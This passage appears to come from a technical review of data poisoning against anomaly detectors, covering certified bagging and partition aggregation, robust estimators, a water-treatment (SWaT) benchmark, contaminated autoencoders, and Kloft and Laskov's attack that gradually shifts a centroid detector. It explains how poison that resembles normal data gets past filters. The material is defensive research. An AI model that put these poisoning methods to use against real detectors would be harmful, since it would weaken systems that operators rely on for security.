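Anomaly detectors learn from unlabeled data, so tests of one-class ensembles are the most relevant. *Bagged One-Class Classifiers In The Presence Of Outliers* applies weighted bagging to several one-class methods on original and contaminated versions of 20 datasets, and reports that the bagged ensembles did better. It estimates the density from one or two features at a time, which is easier than using all features at once.

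The same researchers had earlier published detailed results for a detector that connects all the training records with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest possible network of straight lines. A new record's score is its distance from the nearest line. The detector is extremely sensitive to bad data because every training record, poisoned or not, lies on the tree and scores zero, as does every point on the line joining a poisoned record to the normal data.

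A single poisoned record is missing from 37% of bootstrap samples. If the ensemble averages the distances, a later attack at the same point gets about 37% of the score it would have had without poison. With 20 copies of the record, nearly every sample includes at least one, and the score falls back to almost zero.

The researchers replaced 10% of the normal training records in eight public datasets with outliers and trained 50 trees per ensemble. The table gives the average loss of AUC, in percentage points.

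| Datasets | Single tree | Bagging | Weighted bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with few features for their size | 8.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Four with many features for their size | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| All eight | 7.0 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Weighting works well with few features. On the iris measurements, the loss fell from 9.1 points to 1.2. With many features, density estimates become unreliable and the benefit nearly disappears. On sonar readings with 60 features, the loss was 8.5 points for the single tree and 7.9 for the weighted ensemble, which also had a slightly lower AUC than the single tree.

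These outliers were ordinary members of another class, and the researchers did not choose them to do damage. They also tuned the kernel width separately for each dataset. The results are good evidence about accidental contamination but rather weak evidence about poisoning.

### Turning votes into a guarantee

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) points out that stronger attacks have often broken defenses supported only by experiments. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that poisoning up to a stated amount cannot change a particular decision.

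The simplest certificate comes from partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, a number that depends only on the record's contents, and use it to assign the record to one of k separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part, with any random settings fixed in advance.
3. Classify new records by majority vote.

Adding a record to the training set changes only one part, so it can change only one vote, whatever the record contains. Suppose an operator splits 10,000 records into 101 parts of about 99 each, and 90 of the models raise an alarm at some attack. The alarm needs 51 votes, so an attacker would have to overturn 40 to suppress it, and it is certain to survive up to 39 added records. If the attacker replaces existing records instead, each replacement can affect two parts, the one that loses the old record and the one that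 gains the new one, so the alarm is certain to survive up to 19 replacements.

The operator can calculate this from the existing ensemble, even if its training data are poisoned. If the attacker added at most 39 records, the ensemble would have reached the same decision without them.

The guarantee covers small amounts of poison. Even a unanimous vote of 101 models certifies only 50 added records, or 0.5% of this training set. In general, the limit is about half the number of parts. Splitting the data into more, smaller parts raises the limit but makes each model worse. Roli (2003), in the lecture notes *Tutorial on Fusion of Multiple Pattern Classifiers*, described such splitting as infeasible for small training sets. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images, about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, a more difficult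 set of small photographs, the figure was nine images, or 0.02%.

Bagging also allows a certificate, because a poisoned record affects only the samples that include it. If an attacker replaces r of n records, a random sample of s records avoids all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The share of models voting for any decision can therefore change by at most

δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s

Suppose again that there are 10,000 records, each sample holds 100, and 90% of all possible samples produce a model that raises the alarm. The ensemble still raises the alarm as long as δ is less than 40 percentage points, which allows 50 replaced records. The published certificate is tighter than this simple bound. It solves an optimization problem based on the probabilities of the two most popular labels, and it also covers added and deleted records. Nobody can train a model on every possible sample, so the operator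 has to estimate those probabilities from a finite ensemble, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

A finite ensemble has another weakness if the attacker knows which samples the operator drew. With 101 samples of 100 records each, a record appears in one sample on average, but by chance a few dozen records appear in five or more. Tampering with about ten of these could overturn the alarm. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) address this with hash bagging, which replaces the random draws with a fixed rule that limits how many samples any record can enter.

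Chen and colleagues also calculate how many decisions an attacker can change at once. This is more useful to an operator than a separate certificate for each record. The poison that overturns one alarm may leave others unchanged, so a limit on the total would amount to a limit on the false negative rate.

*On the Robustness of Ensemble-Based Machine Learning Against Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) tests ensembles of random forests experimentally. *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks* (Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, 2025) also reports experiments, on an ensemble that assigns each training record to models according to its estimated risk. This may keep suspicious records together, but if the estimate for one record depends on the others, a single added record could move many others to different models. The argument that one poisoned record can change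 at most one vote would then no longer hold.

### Certifying an anomaly detector

Levine and Feizi, like the two papers on certified bagging, study classifiers that learn from labeled examples. None of this work certifies an anomaly detector. The voting argument doesn't require labels, though, so an operator could train an ordinary detector on each part of the training data and have the detectors vote on whether to raise an alarm.

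Each detector would have to set its threshold from its own part of the data, because a shared threshold taken from the pooled scores would let one poisoned record affect every vote. With separate thresholds, it is acceptable that a single record can ruin a threshold, since this affects only one vote.

The operator can also require fewer votes for an alarm, which protects against missed attacks but causes more false alarms. The table continues the example with 101 detectors and shows how many records can be added with no chance of changing each decision.

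| Votes needed for an alarm | Attack with 90 alarm votes | Normal record with 5 alarm votes |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 39 | 45 |
| 26 | 64 | 20 |
| 11 | 79 | 5 |

The guarantee would be much weaker on network data. Each covariance estimate needs about 200 intervals, so a week of Abilene traffic yields only five parts, and even a unanimous alarm would survive only two added records. Detectors that check one link at a time could work with parts of ten intervals and tolerate up to 50 added records, but they would miss attacks visible only in the correlations between links.

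Identical records have the same hash, so a thousand exact copies of one poisoned record all go into the same part and change a single vote. But the 490 quiet minutes in the earlier example of failed logins would also go into one part, leaving the other detectors with none to train on. Including each record's time in the hash would spread out the quiet minutes, but it would also spread out an attacker's copies.

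The certificate also assumes that each record goes into only one part. The neural network in the water-treatment benchmark scores windows of 30 consecutive readings, so one altered reading appears in up to 30 windows and could change up to 30 votes. Splitting the data into long blocks of time would reduce the overlap. No split helps if an attacker adds chaff to every interval, because the chaff then reaches every part.

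## Accuracy on clean data against losses under contamination

Splitting a training set into many parts makes each model less accurate, even if nobody has poisoned the data. Robust estimators also lose accuracy on clean data, because they limit the influence of records that may be good. Statistical theory predicts this loss for medians and covariance matrices. In tests of whole detectors, though, most of the differences seem to have other causes.

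### Statistical efficiency

The efficiency of an estimator is the variance of the best possible estimator divided by its own variance, when both use the same number of clean records. An estimator with an efficiency of 50% needs twice as many records to be as precise as the best one.

For large samples, the variance of an estimate is the average of its squared influence function, divided by the sample size n. If the data are standard normal, the influence function of the mean is x, and x² averages 1. The influence function of the median is ±1.253, which squares to 1.571, so the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 1/1.571, or 64%. The same calculation gives 0.5 for the standard deviation and 1.166² = 1.360 for the MAD, so the MAD's efficiency relative to the standard deviation is 0.5/1.360, or 37%.

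The MCD starts from the most tightly packed subset of the records, so its efficiency depends on the size of that subset and on the number of measurements. *Influence function and efficiency of the minimum covariance determinant scatter matrix estimator* (Croux and Haesbroeck, 1999) works out the variances for normal and similar data. The MCD rows below cover its variance estimates and use the efficiencies listed by Hubert and colleagues.

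| Estimator | Efficiency on normal data | Records needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 1,570 |
| MAD | 37% | 2,720 |
| MCD, 2 measurements, half the records | 6% | 16,700 |
| MCD, 2 measurements, 75% of the records | 26.2% | 3,820 |
| MCD, 2 measurements, half plus reweighting | 45.5% | 2,200 |
| MCD, 10 measurements, half the records | 20.5% | 4,880 |
| MCD, 10 measurements, 75% of the records | 45.9% | 2,180 |
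| MCD, 10 measurements, half plus reweighting | 82% | 1,220 |

Reweighting is better than using the larger subset because it gains about as much efficiency, or more, without lowering the breakdown point.

An alarm limit can be set at the mean plus three standard deviations or, more robustly, at the median plus three rescaled MADs. With 1,000 normal records, the ordinary limit has a standard error of 0.07 and the robust limit has one of 0.12. The share of normal records above the limit should be 0.135%, but it will typically lie between 0.11% and 0.17% with the ordinary limit and between 0.09% and 0.20% with the robust one. With 100,000 records, both standard errors are about 0.01 and the difference hardly matters. However, if 5% of the records are extreme poison, the robust limit rises from 3.0 to 3.3 no matter how many records the operator collects.

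The precision lost by using robust estimators also depends on the distribution of the data. On a Laplace distribution, the median has half the variance of the mean, and the MAD needs 1.7 times as many records as the standard deviation, compared with 2.7 times on normally distributed data. Nelson found heavy tails in the residuals of network traffic, so the figures for normally distributed data probably overstate the loss there.

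### Costs that efficiency leaves out

Efficiency calculations assume that all clean records come from one distribution. Suppose a nightly backup takes half an hour, about 2% of the day, and looks nothing like the rest of the traffic on 41 links. An ordinary covariance estimate includes the backup records, and by the masking formula, a cluster of that size has a squared distance of at most 47. The cutoff is about 61, so the backup raises no alarm. The MCD leaves the cluster out, so at five-minute intervals the operator gets six false alarms every night, and more training data will not reduce them.

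Robust methods can also take longer to fit. In the water-treatment benchmark by Ozbek and colleagues, PCA trained on about 277,000 records in 1.5 seconds, while the MCD took 6.2 seconds for 50,000. That is about 23 times as long per record, but still trivial for a model that an operator retrains weekly.

Without chaff, ANTIDOTE had a slightly lower average AUC than PCA. The usual loss is probably smaller, because Nelson tested ANTIDOTE in the two weeks when PCA performed best.

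### Eleven detectors on water-treatment data

The Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) testbed is a small working treatment plant built for security research. Its best-known dataset covers 11 days, the last four of them with attacks, and has a reading from 51 sensors and actuators every second. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, the August 2026 paper by Ozbek and colleagues, compares 11 detectors on this data under three kinds of contamination:

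- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the training set as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average of the normal data.
- Feature noise alters existing normal records by adding Gaussian noise to every measurement.

The budgets were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set, and the researchers ran every combination with three random seeds. In the table, "largest loss" means the biggest drop in F1 across the 12 combinations of contamination and budget.

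| Detector | What makes a record suspicious | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | The network rebuilds its 30-second window badly | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Its surroundings are emptier than its neighbors' | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Other records all lie in similar directions | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
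| Autoencoder | The network rebuilds the record badly | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbor (KNN) | Its fifth-nearest training record is far away | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | It has low similarity to the support vectors | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| PCA | It has a large residual | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms (HBOS) | Its individual values are rare | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
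| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | It is far from any large cluster | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits isolate it quickly | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| MCD | It has a large robust distance | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

A detector that flagged every record would score 0.22, because about 12% of the test records are attacks. At their worst, LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better than that. Random injection at a budget of only 1% cut KNN's score from 0.848 to 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to 0.440.

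KNN's scoring method shows why the neighbor-based detectors are so fragile. A record's score depends only on its distance to the fifth-nearest training record, so five copies of a planned attack, or 0.01% of the 50,000 training records, reduce that attack's score to zero.

Feature noise had almost no effect on any detector, but the noise was very weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of each measurement's standard deviation, which adds about 2% to the variance of the altered records. Even when a tenth of the records were altered, the total variance rose by only about 0.2%.

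### Why the robust covariance did worse than plain PCA

At first glance, this result counts against robust statistics. The MCD lost 0.126, while PCA, whose breakdown point is practically zero, lost 0.045. Poison never made up more than 9.1% of the training set. According to the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, its MCD tolerates up to (n − p − 1)/2 outliers, which is just under half of the 50,000 records here.

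This is partly because a high breakdown point protects against arbitrarily extreme values, and the benchmark had none. The injected records came from real attacks on real equipment, with readings that the plant could produce. PCA lacks this protection, so a reading of one million would have distorted it.

The plant's data are also poorly suited to the MCD. Many of the variables are pumps and valves that stay in one state for long periods, and such repeated values lower the MCD's breakdown point or make it fail outright. Because the plant alternates between filling and draining its tanks, the MCD may also fit one phase and treat the other as abnormal. Ozbek and colleagues did not test these explanations, but the MCD's false negative rate on clean data had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points across the three seeds, about ten times that of PCA, which suggests that its choice of records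 was unstable even without poisoning.

Inefficiency cannot explain the MCD's low clean score. Even at an efficiency of 20%, 50,000 records are worth 10,000, which is plenty for 44 measurements. (Consecutive seconds are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but the same is true for PCA.)

### Why the one-class SVM held up

The SVM used ν = 0.01, so at most 1% of the training records could lie outside its boundary. When 9.1% of the training records were poison, at least 89% of those attack records had to lie inside the boundary. F1 still never fell by more than 0.068.

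The main reason is that, for every contaminated model, the researchers replaced the boundary with a new alarm threshold, chosen to maximize F1 on a clean, labeled validation set. The poison therefore only had to keep scoring lower than most normal records, whichever side of the boundary it was on.

The kernel was also wide. Ozbek and colleagues used the "scale" setting, which ties γ to the variance of the data and gives two randomly chosen training records an average similarity of at least e⁻², or 14%. The earlier calculation, in which the SVM accepts a compact cluster once ε reaches half of ν, assumed that the cluster had almost no similarity to normal data. A wide kernel blurs such clusters into their surroundings. It also blurs fine detail in the normal data, which may be why the SVM's clean F1 was below those of the neighbor-based methods.

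The SVM's own boundary can perform very poorly even when the training data isn't poisoned. In *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested it on SWaT, where it scored 0.08 on a version of F1 that counts attacks as events. PCA, with a threshold chosen from five candidates, scored 0.60.

### Isolation forest

*Malicious Overtones* (2019), a paper on detecting data theft, explains the idea behind the isolation forest: anomalies are few and different, so it takes fewer yes-or-no questions to separate one from the rest. The version in the SWaT benchmark works as follows:

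1. Draw 256 training records at random.
2. Pick a random measurement and a random split value, and divide the records into two groups.
3. Keep splitting each group in the same way until every record is alone.
4. Build 100 such trees. Score a new record by 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits it passes through and c is the average for a random tree of that size, about 10.2 for 256 records.

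Few of these trees are free of poison, but their small samples still help by thinning out clusters. Suppose a cluster of poison makes up 9% of the data and two splits separate it from the rest. In a sample of 256, the cluster has about 23 records, and isolating one of them takes roughly 5.4 more splits. That record's anomaly score is 2^(−7.4/10.2), or 0.61, while an ordinary record gets about 0.5. If each tree used all 304,000 records, the cluster would have nearly 28,000, and its score would fall to 0.54. *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022) reports a related effect on a synthetic dataset, where the F1 of an isolation forest fell as the training set grew.

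The isolation forest's loss of 0.000 therefore has a plausible mechanism. However, the forest missed 42% of attack records on clean data, and a detector that catches only the most obvious attacks has less performance to lose when its training data is contaminated.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark's most generous assumption is that the operator has a clean validation set. The set held about 67,000 records, including about 8,200 labeled attacks, and an operator with that many examples could train an ordinary classifier. Without labels, the operator would have to set the threshold from the training scores. At the 10% budget, flagging the top 5% of those scores would let at least 45% of the poison pass as normal. The benchmark therefore measures damage to the ranking of records and provides little evidence about how a complete detector that sets its own threshold would perform.

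One attack also makes up about 63% of the attack records in the benchmark. It is the longest in SWaT and lasted 9.5 hours, according to *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019). A detector that caught only this attack and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.77, which is as good as the histogram method and better than the isolation forest, CBLOF and the MCD. Some of the stability in the table may simply be because this attack remained easy to detect.

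Garg and colleagues shortened that attack because it biased their results. Their PCA detector, which also kept 90% of the variance, then had a pointwise F1 of 0.395, compared with 0.813 in the benchmark. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the long attack may not explain the whole gap. Scores that count a whole attack as detected once a single point in it is flagged are even less reliable here. *RoCA* (2025) reports that a simple baseline beat many deep models on SWaT under two scoring rules that credit whole attacks, and attributes this to the high share of long anomalies.

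The data split causes another problem. The researchers assigned individual seconds at random to training, validation and test sets, so the training set often contains a record from within a few seconds of a test record. This helps neighbor-based detectors recognize normal records, which raises their clean F1. After injection, it makes attacks harder to detect, because the training set contains near-copies of a test attack that the detector has learned as normal. The split therefore probably exaggerates both the clean advantage of LOF, ABOD and KNN and their collapse, although the collapse is still realistic for an attacker who plans to repeat the same attack.

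Even the clean baseline may not be entirely clean. Ozbek and colleagues describe their pool as a combination of the normal and attack files, but it has 449,919 records, the same number that *Coupled Attention Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2023) gives for the attack period alone. If the pool was the attack period, most of the detectors learned normal behavior from the gaps between attacks. The 2019 sequence-to-sequence paper shows a water-level sensor that remained unstable after an attack had ended, during a period labeled normal.

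The LSTM autoencoder was trained on the normal file, and its test attacks came from the second half of the attack period. Its poison came from the training part of the random split used for the other detectors. That split covers the whole attack period, so some of the poison was probably recorded during the same attacks that appear in the autoencoder's test set.

The neural networks were tuned more heavily than most of the other detectors, which kept their default or near-default settings. The researchers tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM autoencoder, and ranked the finalists partly by their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which favored robust configurations. The neural networks still lost more than PCA and the SVM.

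The results in the table come from one plant, and none of the contamination was an optimized attack. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* studies algorithms that generate poison specifically for neural detectors that keep learning in operation. Nobody has shown that the ranking in the table would hold if poison were designed separately for each detector, and PCA in particular does badly against chaff designed for it.

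### Autoencoders on network traffic

An autoencoder minimizes ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between a record and its rebuilt copy. If attack records are in the training set, the network learns to rebuild them too, so their errors shrink. Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested an autoencoder and five other deep detectors on three network traffic datasets, with up to 12% contamination and 20 runs per setting.

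The same group followed this up with a possible repair. Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, added a second term to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z − c‖²

Here z is the compressed version of the record, c is a center that the network learns, and λ sets how strongly z is pulled towards c. The idea is that normal records will cluster around c and attacks will not. The table gives F1 in percent at 0% and 12% contamination.

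| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 93.8, 69.9 | 94.2, 81.3 | 60.2, 23.4 |
| Autoencoder with learned center | 94.7, 93.3 | 92.4, 91.8 | 63.0, 42.0 |
| DAGMM (fits a Gaussian mixture to compressed records) | 93.8, 40.7 | 86.0, 77.7 | 41.7, 15.9 |
| DUAD (keeps retraining on its tightest clusters) | 96.8, 91.3 | 92.6, 78.7 | 57.3, 43.3 |
| NeuTraLAD (learns to recognize altered copies of a record) | 93.7, 81.7 | 94.4, 82.1 | 61.7, 24.8 |

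With the learned center, F1 on clean data fell by 1.8 points on NSL-KDD and rose on the other two datasets. If that held generally, the learned center would protect against contamination with very little loss of accuracy on clean data.

For a fixed set of compressed records, the c that minimizes the second term is their mean, which has a breakdown point of 1/n. The method therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that a median would offer, though this does not prove that it fails, because the network can adjust its compression as it learns.

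The reported figures also make it hard to say how much the new term contributed. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the results for the autoencoder with a learned center are identical to those in the 2022 paper for its autoencoder, which already had a penalty on the size of z. In the 2022 paper, DUAD has an F1 of 91.5 on NSL-KDD at 12% contamination. In the later paper, DUAD has an F1 of 78.7 there, and the 91.5 is listed for a version with a learned center.

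KDDCUP is also a strange test. About 80% of its records are attacks, so Nkashama and colleagues swapped the labels to make "normal" the majority class. The detectors were therefore trained on attack traffic contaminated with ordinary traffic.

As in the SWaT benchmark, the researchers set thresholds with labeled data, here a fifth of the test set. Some severe failures are also not visible in the averages. In the 2022 experiments, contaminating the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 training set with only bot attacks, at a rate of 1%, lowered the autoencoder's F1 from 63% to 53%, and the autoencoder no longer detected any bot attacks.

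### Is there a general trade-off?

In the SWaT table, the detectors with the best clean scores tend to have the largest losses under contamination, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between the two columns. This pattern comes from a gap between two groups of detectors. LOF, ABOD, KNN and the two autoencoders can fit fine detail in the training data, so they model normal behavior well but learn injected attacks just as readily. Among the other six detectors, clean scores and losses are essentially uncorrelated (about −0.1). PCA outperforms the MCD both on clean data and under contamination.

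NeuTraLAD fits the same pattern on CIC-IoT23, a dataset of traffic from household and other connected devices. Nkashama and colleagues found that it had the highest F1 on clean data, 85.2%, but lost more than 30 points at 12% contamination.

Madani and Valjic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, compared an autoencoder with the principal component classifier of Shyu and colleagues, retraining both on records the models had classified themselves. The autoencoder's detection rate was more stable, whereas in the SWaT benchmark PCA was far more stable. The two studies used different data, forms of PCA and sources of contamination, so an operator could not rely on either ranking elsewhere.

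A very flexible model probably has to trade some accuracy on clean data for robustness, because it cannot distinguish a rare normal state from an injected attack. The evidence that robustness itself must reduce accuracy is much weaker. Reweighting makes the MCD much more efficient without lowering its breakdown point, so at least some of the lost accuracy comes from crude estimators rather than from robustness itself.

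An operator's choice depends on how likely contamination is. On the SWaT figures, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 is 0.068 higher than PCA's on clean data and 0.329 lower when each is at its worst. PCA therefore has the better average F1 once the chance of such contamination exceeds 0.068/(0.068 + 0.329), or about 17%. This number is rough because the two detectors had different test sets. An operator who fears an attacker should set the break-even point lower, because the attacker will choose the poison after learning which detector is in use.

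## Why poison that resembles normal data gets through

An attacker who knows that the operator uses a robust detector can avoid extreme records. Inlier-mimicking poison consists of records that each look normal and do harm only together. Examples are the long-lasting chaff that low-rank methods absorb and the slow boiling-frog schedules. Outlier filters find few extreme records to remove in such cases, and no method that sees only the training data can prevent all of the harm.

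### Two clean distributions that look the same

Suppose normal records follow one of two distributions, F₁ or F₂, and the operator does not know which. The attacker adds poison from H₁ in the first case and from H₂ in the second. If he can arrange that

(1 − ε)F₁ + εH₁ = (1 − ε)F₂ + εH₂

then the training data look the same in both cases, however many records the operator collects.

He can do this whenever the total variation distance between F₁ and F₂ is at most ε/(1 − ε). This distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. To build the poison, the attacker adds records wherever the other distribution is denser, which raises both mixtures to the upper outline of the two density curves. The area under that outline is 1 + TV. Since clean records make up only 1 − ε of the data, the mixture needs a total area of (1 − ε)(1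 + TV), which must not exceed 1. Rearranging gives the condition. (If the total is below 1, he fills the gap with the same extra records in both cases.)

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means δ apart, the total variation distance (TV) is 2Φ(δ/2) − 1. At ε = 10%, the limit is 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, so Φ(δ/2) = 0.556 and δ = 0.28. Any estimator gives the same answer in both cases, but the true means are 0.28 apart, so in at least one case it is wrong by 0.14 or more.

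This is also the largest shift that 10% poison can cause in the median, and the two numbers are equal at every ε below one half. So no estimator of a normal center does better than the median in the worst case.

The poison that achieves this resembles normal data. Half of it lies within about 1.3 standard deviations of the true center and 98% lies within three, so discarding outliers first would remove almost none of it.

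### From the center to the alarm limit

The next table compares this overlapping poison with the earlier cluster at 10. Each makes up 10% of the training set. The alarm limit is the center plus three times the estimated spread, and the attacks again follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.

| Poison | Limit from mean and standard deviation | Attacks missed | Limit from median and MAD | Attacks missed |
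|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 16% | 3.0 | 16% |
| All at 10 | 10.4 | 100% | 3.6 | 34% |
| Overlapping | 3.3 | 25% | 3.4 | 27% |

Robust estimates help greatly against the clustered poison but don't help against poison that overlaps the normal data. The overlapping poison shifts both the mean and the median by 0.14. It increases the standard deviation by 6% and the rescaled MAD by 8%, so the robust limit ends up slightly higher than the non-robust one.

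Shifting the center by 0.14 would, on its own, raise the share of missed attacks from 16% to only 19%. As in the earlier examples, most of the damage comes from the change in spread. Whether the poison matters depends on the values the attacks produce. An attack that always produces 3.2 goes from always caught to always missed, while one that produces 9 still raises an alarm.

The calculation assumes that legitimate data follow a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the tail is much less certain than the center, because a cluster of unusual records may be either poison or a legitimate activity such as the nightly backup. When 10% of the training data is poison, this doubt can extend to an activity that makes up as much as a ninth of legitimate traffic. An attacker can add ordinary records until the activity's share of the data falls to 10%, the same share it would have if he had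 planted all of it. If the activity is legitimate, a detector that flags the cluster raises false alarms on 11% of legitimate traffic.

A smaller ε narrows this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. An attacker who controls one record in 100,000 can still decide how the detector treats inputs that almost never appear in normal traffic. In 2026, Spelter and colleagues used that amount of poison to plant backdoors that worked on such inputs, since the trigger hardly ever occurs naturally. They attacked neural networks rather than robust estimators, but the overlap argument applies to any learner. The similarity-targeted injection in the 2026 water-treatment benchmark is a milder case that didn't take the detector into account.

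### Moving a centroid from the inside

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can move a detector using only records that it accepts. The detector has a center c, the mean of its n training records, and a fixed radius r. It raises an alarm at any record further than r from c. Any other record x enters the training set and replaces an old one:

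c ← c + (x − x_old)/n

In the easiest version to analyze, the detector removes a copy of the current mean instead of an actual record, so x_old is c. The analysis assumes that the detector starts from clean data and that the attacker knows c and r throughout. An attacker could learn roughly the same model by recording traffic to the same application.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack A that lies outside the sphere. The detector discards any record outside the sphere, so his best choice is the point on the surface closest to A. This record moves the center towards A by r/n, which is further than any other accepted record would move it. The sphere moves with its center, so he can place the next record slightly closer to A, and he repeats this until the sphere covers A.

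Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the displacement D, the distance that the center has moved towards A, in radii. An attack 1.18 radii from the original center needs a displacement of 0.18. They give three results:

- If the detector never forgets a record, i poisoned records achieve at most D = ln(1 + i/n). The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with D. Nelson and Joseph had found this in 2006.
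- If the detector keeps only n records, D = i/n, and the effort grows in proportion to D.
- If a share ν of the incoming records is poison and the rest is clean, the expected displacement never exceeds ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts.

In the third result, a poisoned record moves the center forward by 1/n of a radius, where n is the number of records averaged. Once the center has moved D radii, a clean record pulls it back by D/n of a radius on average, because clean records still center on the original mean. If a fraction ν of the records is poisoned, the two effects cancel when ν = (1 − ν)D.

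The table applies the results to a detector with n = 1,000.

| Displacement needed | Poisoned records, nothing forgotten | Poisoned records, window of 1,000 | Share of traffic needed when clean records keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83% |

A detector that keeps all its past training data is well protected against distant attacks, but it cannot adapt to legitimate changes in the data. It also has little protection against an attack just outside the sphere that it classifies as normal.

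Kloft and Laskov also tried a rule that removes the training record most similar to the new one, which should preserve the variety of the data. In simulations with 100 training records, the attack still progressed linearly, and in high dimensions it progressed faster than against the simplest version.

### What the acceptance test replaces

The center is an ordinary mean, but the acceptance test prevents any single record from moving it by more than r/n. The test therefore limits each record's influence, as a bounded influence function would.

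This bound is fairly loose, however. For one normal measurement and a false positive rate of 0.1%, r is 3.3 standard deviations, so 10% poison can move the center by 0.11 × 3.3 = 0.37 standard deviations. Using the median would limit the shift to 0.14. With 400 independent measurements, r grows to about 22, and 10% poison can move the center by 2.5 standard deviations. Taking the median of each measurement separately does no better, since 10% poison can then shift the center by a total of 2.8.

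If the covariance is known, the unavoidable error is still only 0.14, because the overlap of two round normal distributions depends only on the distance between their centers. Defenses could therefore improve a lot in high dimensions. A spectral filter could achieve some of that improvement, since this poison all lies in one direction.

### Capping the false alarms

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) assumes that the detector accepts every clean record. As the sphere moves, though, some clean records fall outside it and stop pulling the center back, so the poison's effective share grows. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to watch the false positive rate. If it exceeds a cap α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state. The limit then becomes

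[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts all clean records. The cap keeps the limit close to that value, but it does not expose an attacker who stays within the limit. Such an attacker can succeed without causing many false alarms if his share of the traffic is large enough for his chosen attack.

To apply the cap, the operator must know which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data, for example for 24 hours, and updating the detector only after estimating the false-alarm rate. The proof also assumes that the clean data is symmetric along the direction of the attack, which may not be true of real traffic.

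### Tests on web requests

The theory was tested on 2,950 web requests, drawn at random from 145,069 recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin. The attacks were 69 instances of 20 real exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing security. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

In the first experiment, the attacker controlled all incoming traffic and the detector had 250 training records. Poison equal to 2–35% of the training set was enough to hide an exploit. The attack progressed at about half the theoretical speed, probably because real requests could only approximate the ideal poison.

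Kloft and Laskov built the poison by joining pieces of ordinary requests. A web server ignores extra content in some parts of a request, so an attacker can add content there without causing an error. These requests can be unusually long, which an operator might notice.

For the second experiment, they calculated the share of traffic that an attacker would need for each exploit. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so the required shares were between 5.5% and 15.2%. Simulations agreed closely with the two extremes:

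| Exploit | Displacement needed | Predicted share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin (closest) | 0.058 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS WebDAV (furthest) | 0.179 | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The proof and the experiment agree unusually well, but a guarantee can be true and still not help much. At ν = 10%, the center can never move more than 0.11 radii, but that is enough to hide several of the exploits because, although the detector separated them from normal requests almost perfectly on clean data, the margin was narrow.

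Poison that resembles normal data may also get past an ensemble. One published method trains many small models on parts of the data and excludes from the training set any record that some of them flag as anomalous. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker who knows the models can craft records that none of them flag, but they did not test this.

### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

A detector that filters its own training data has a further weakness if nothing keeps the clean data in place. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated this weakness on network coordinates. In such a system, each computer in a network assigns itself a position, so that the distance between two computers' positions predicts the delay between them. Each computer regularly requests its peers' positions, measures the actual delay, and moves its own position closer to or further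 from theirs to reduce the mismatch.

An existing defense ignored suspicious peers. Each computer calculated the Mahalanobis distance between each new report and those it had already accepted, and rejected reports that were too far away. A second filter checked for sudden changes. Both filters worked against attackers who reported random positions.

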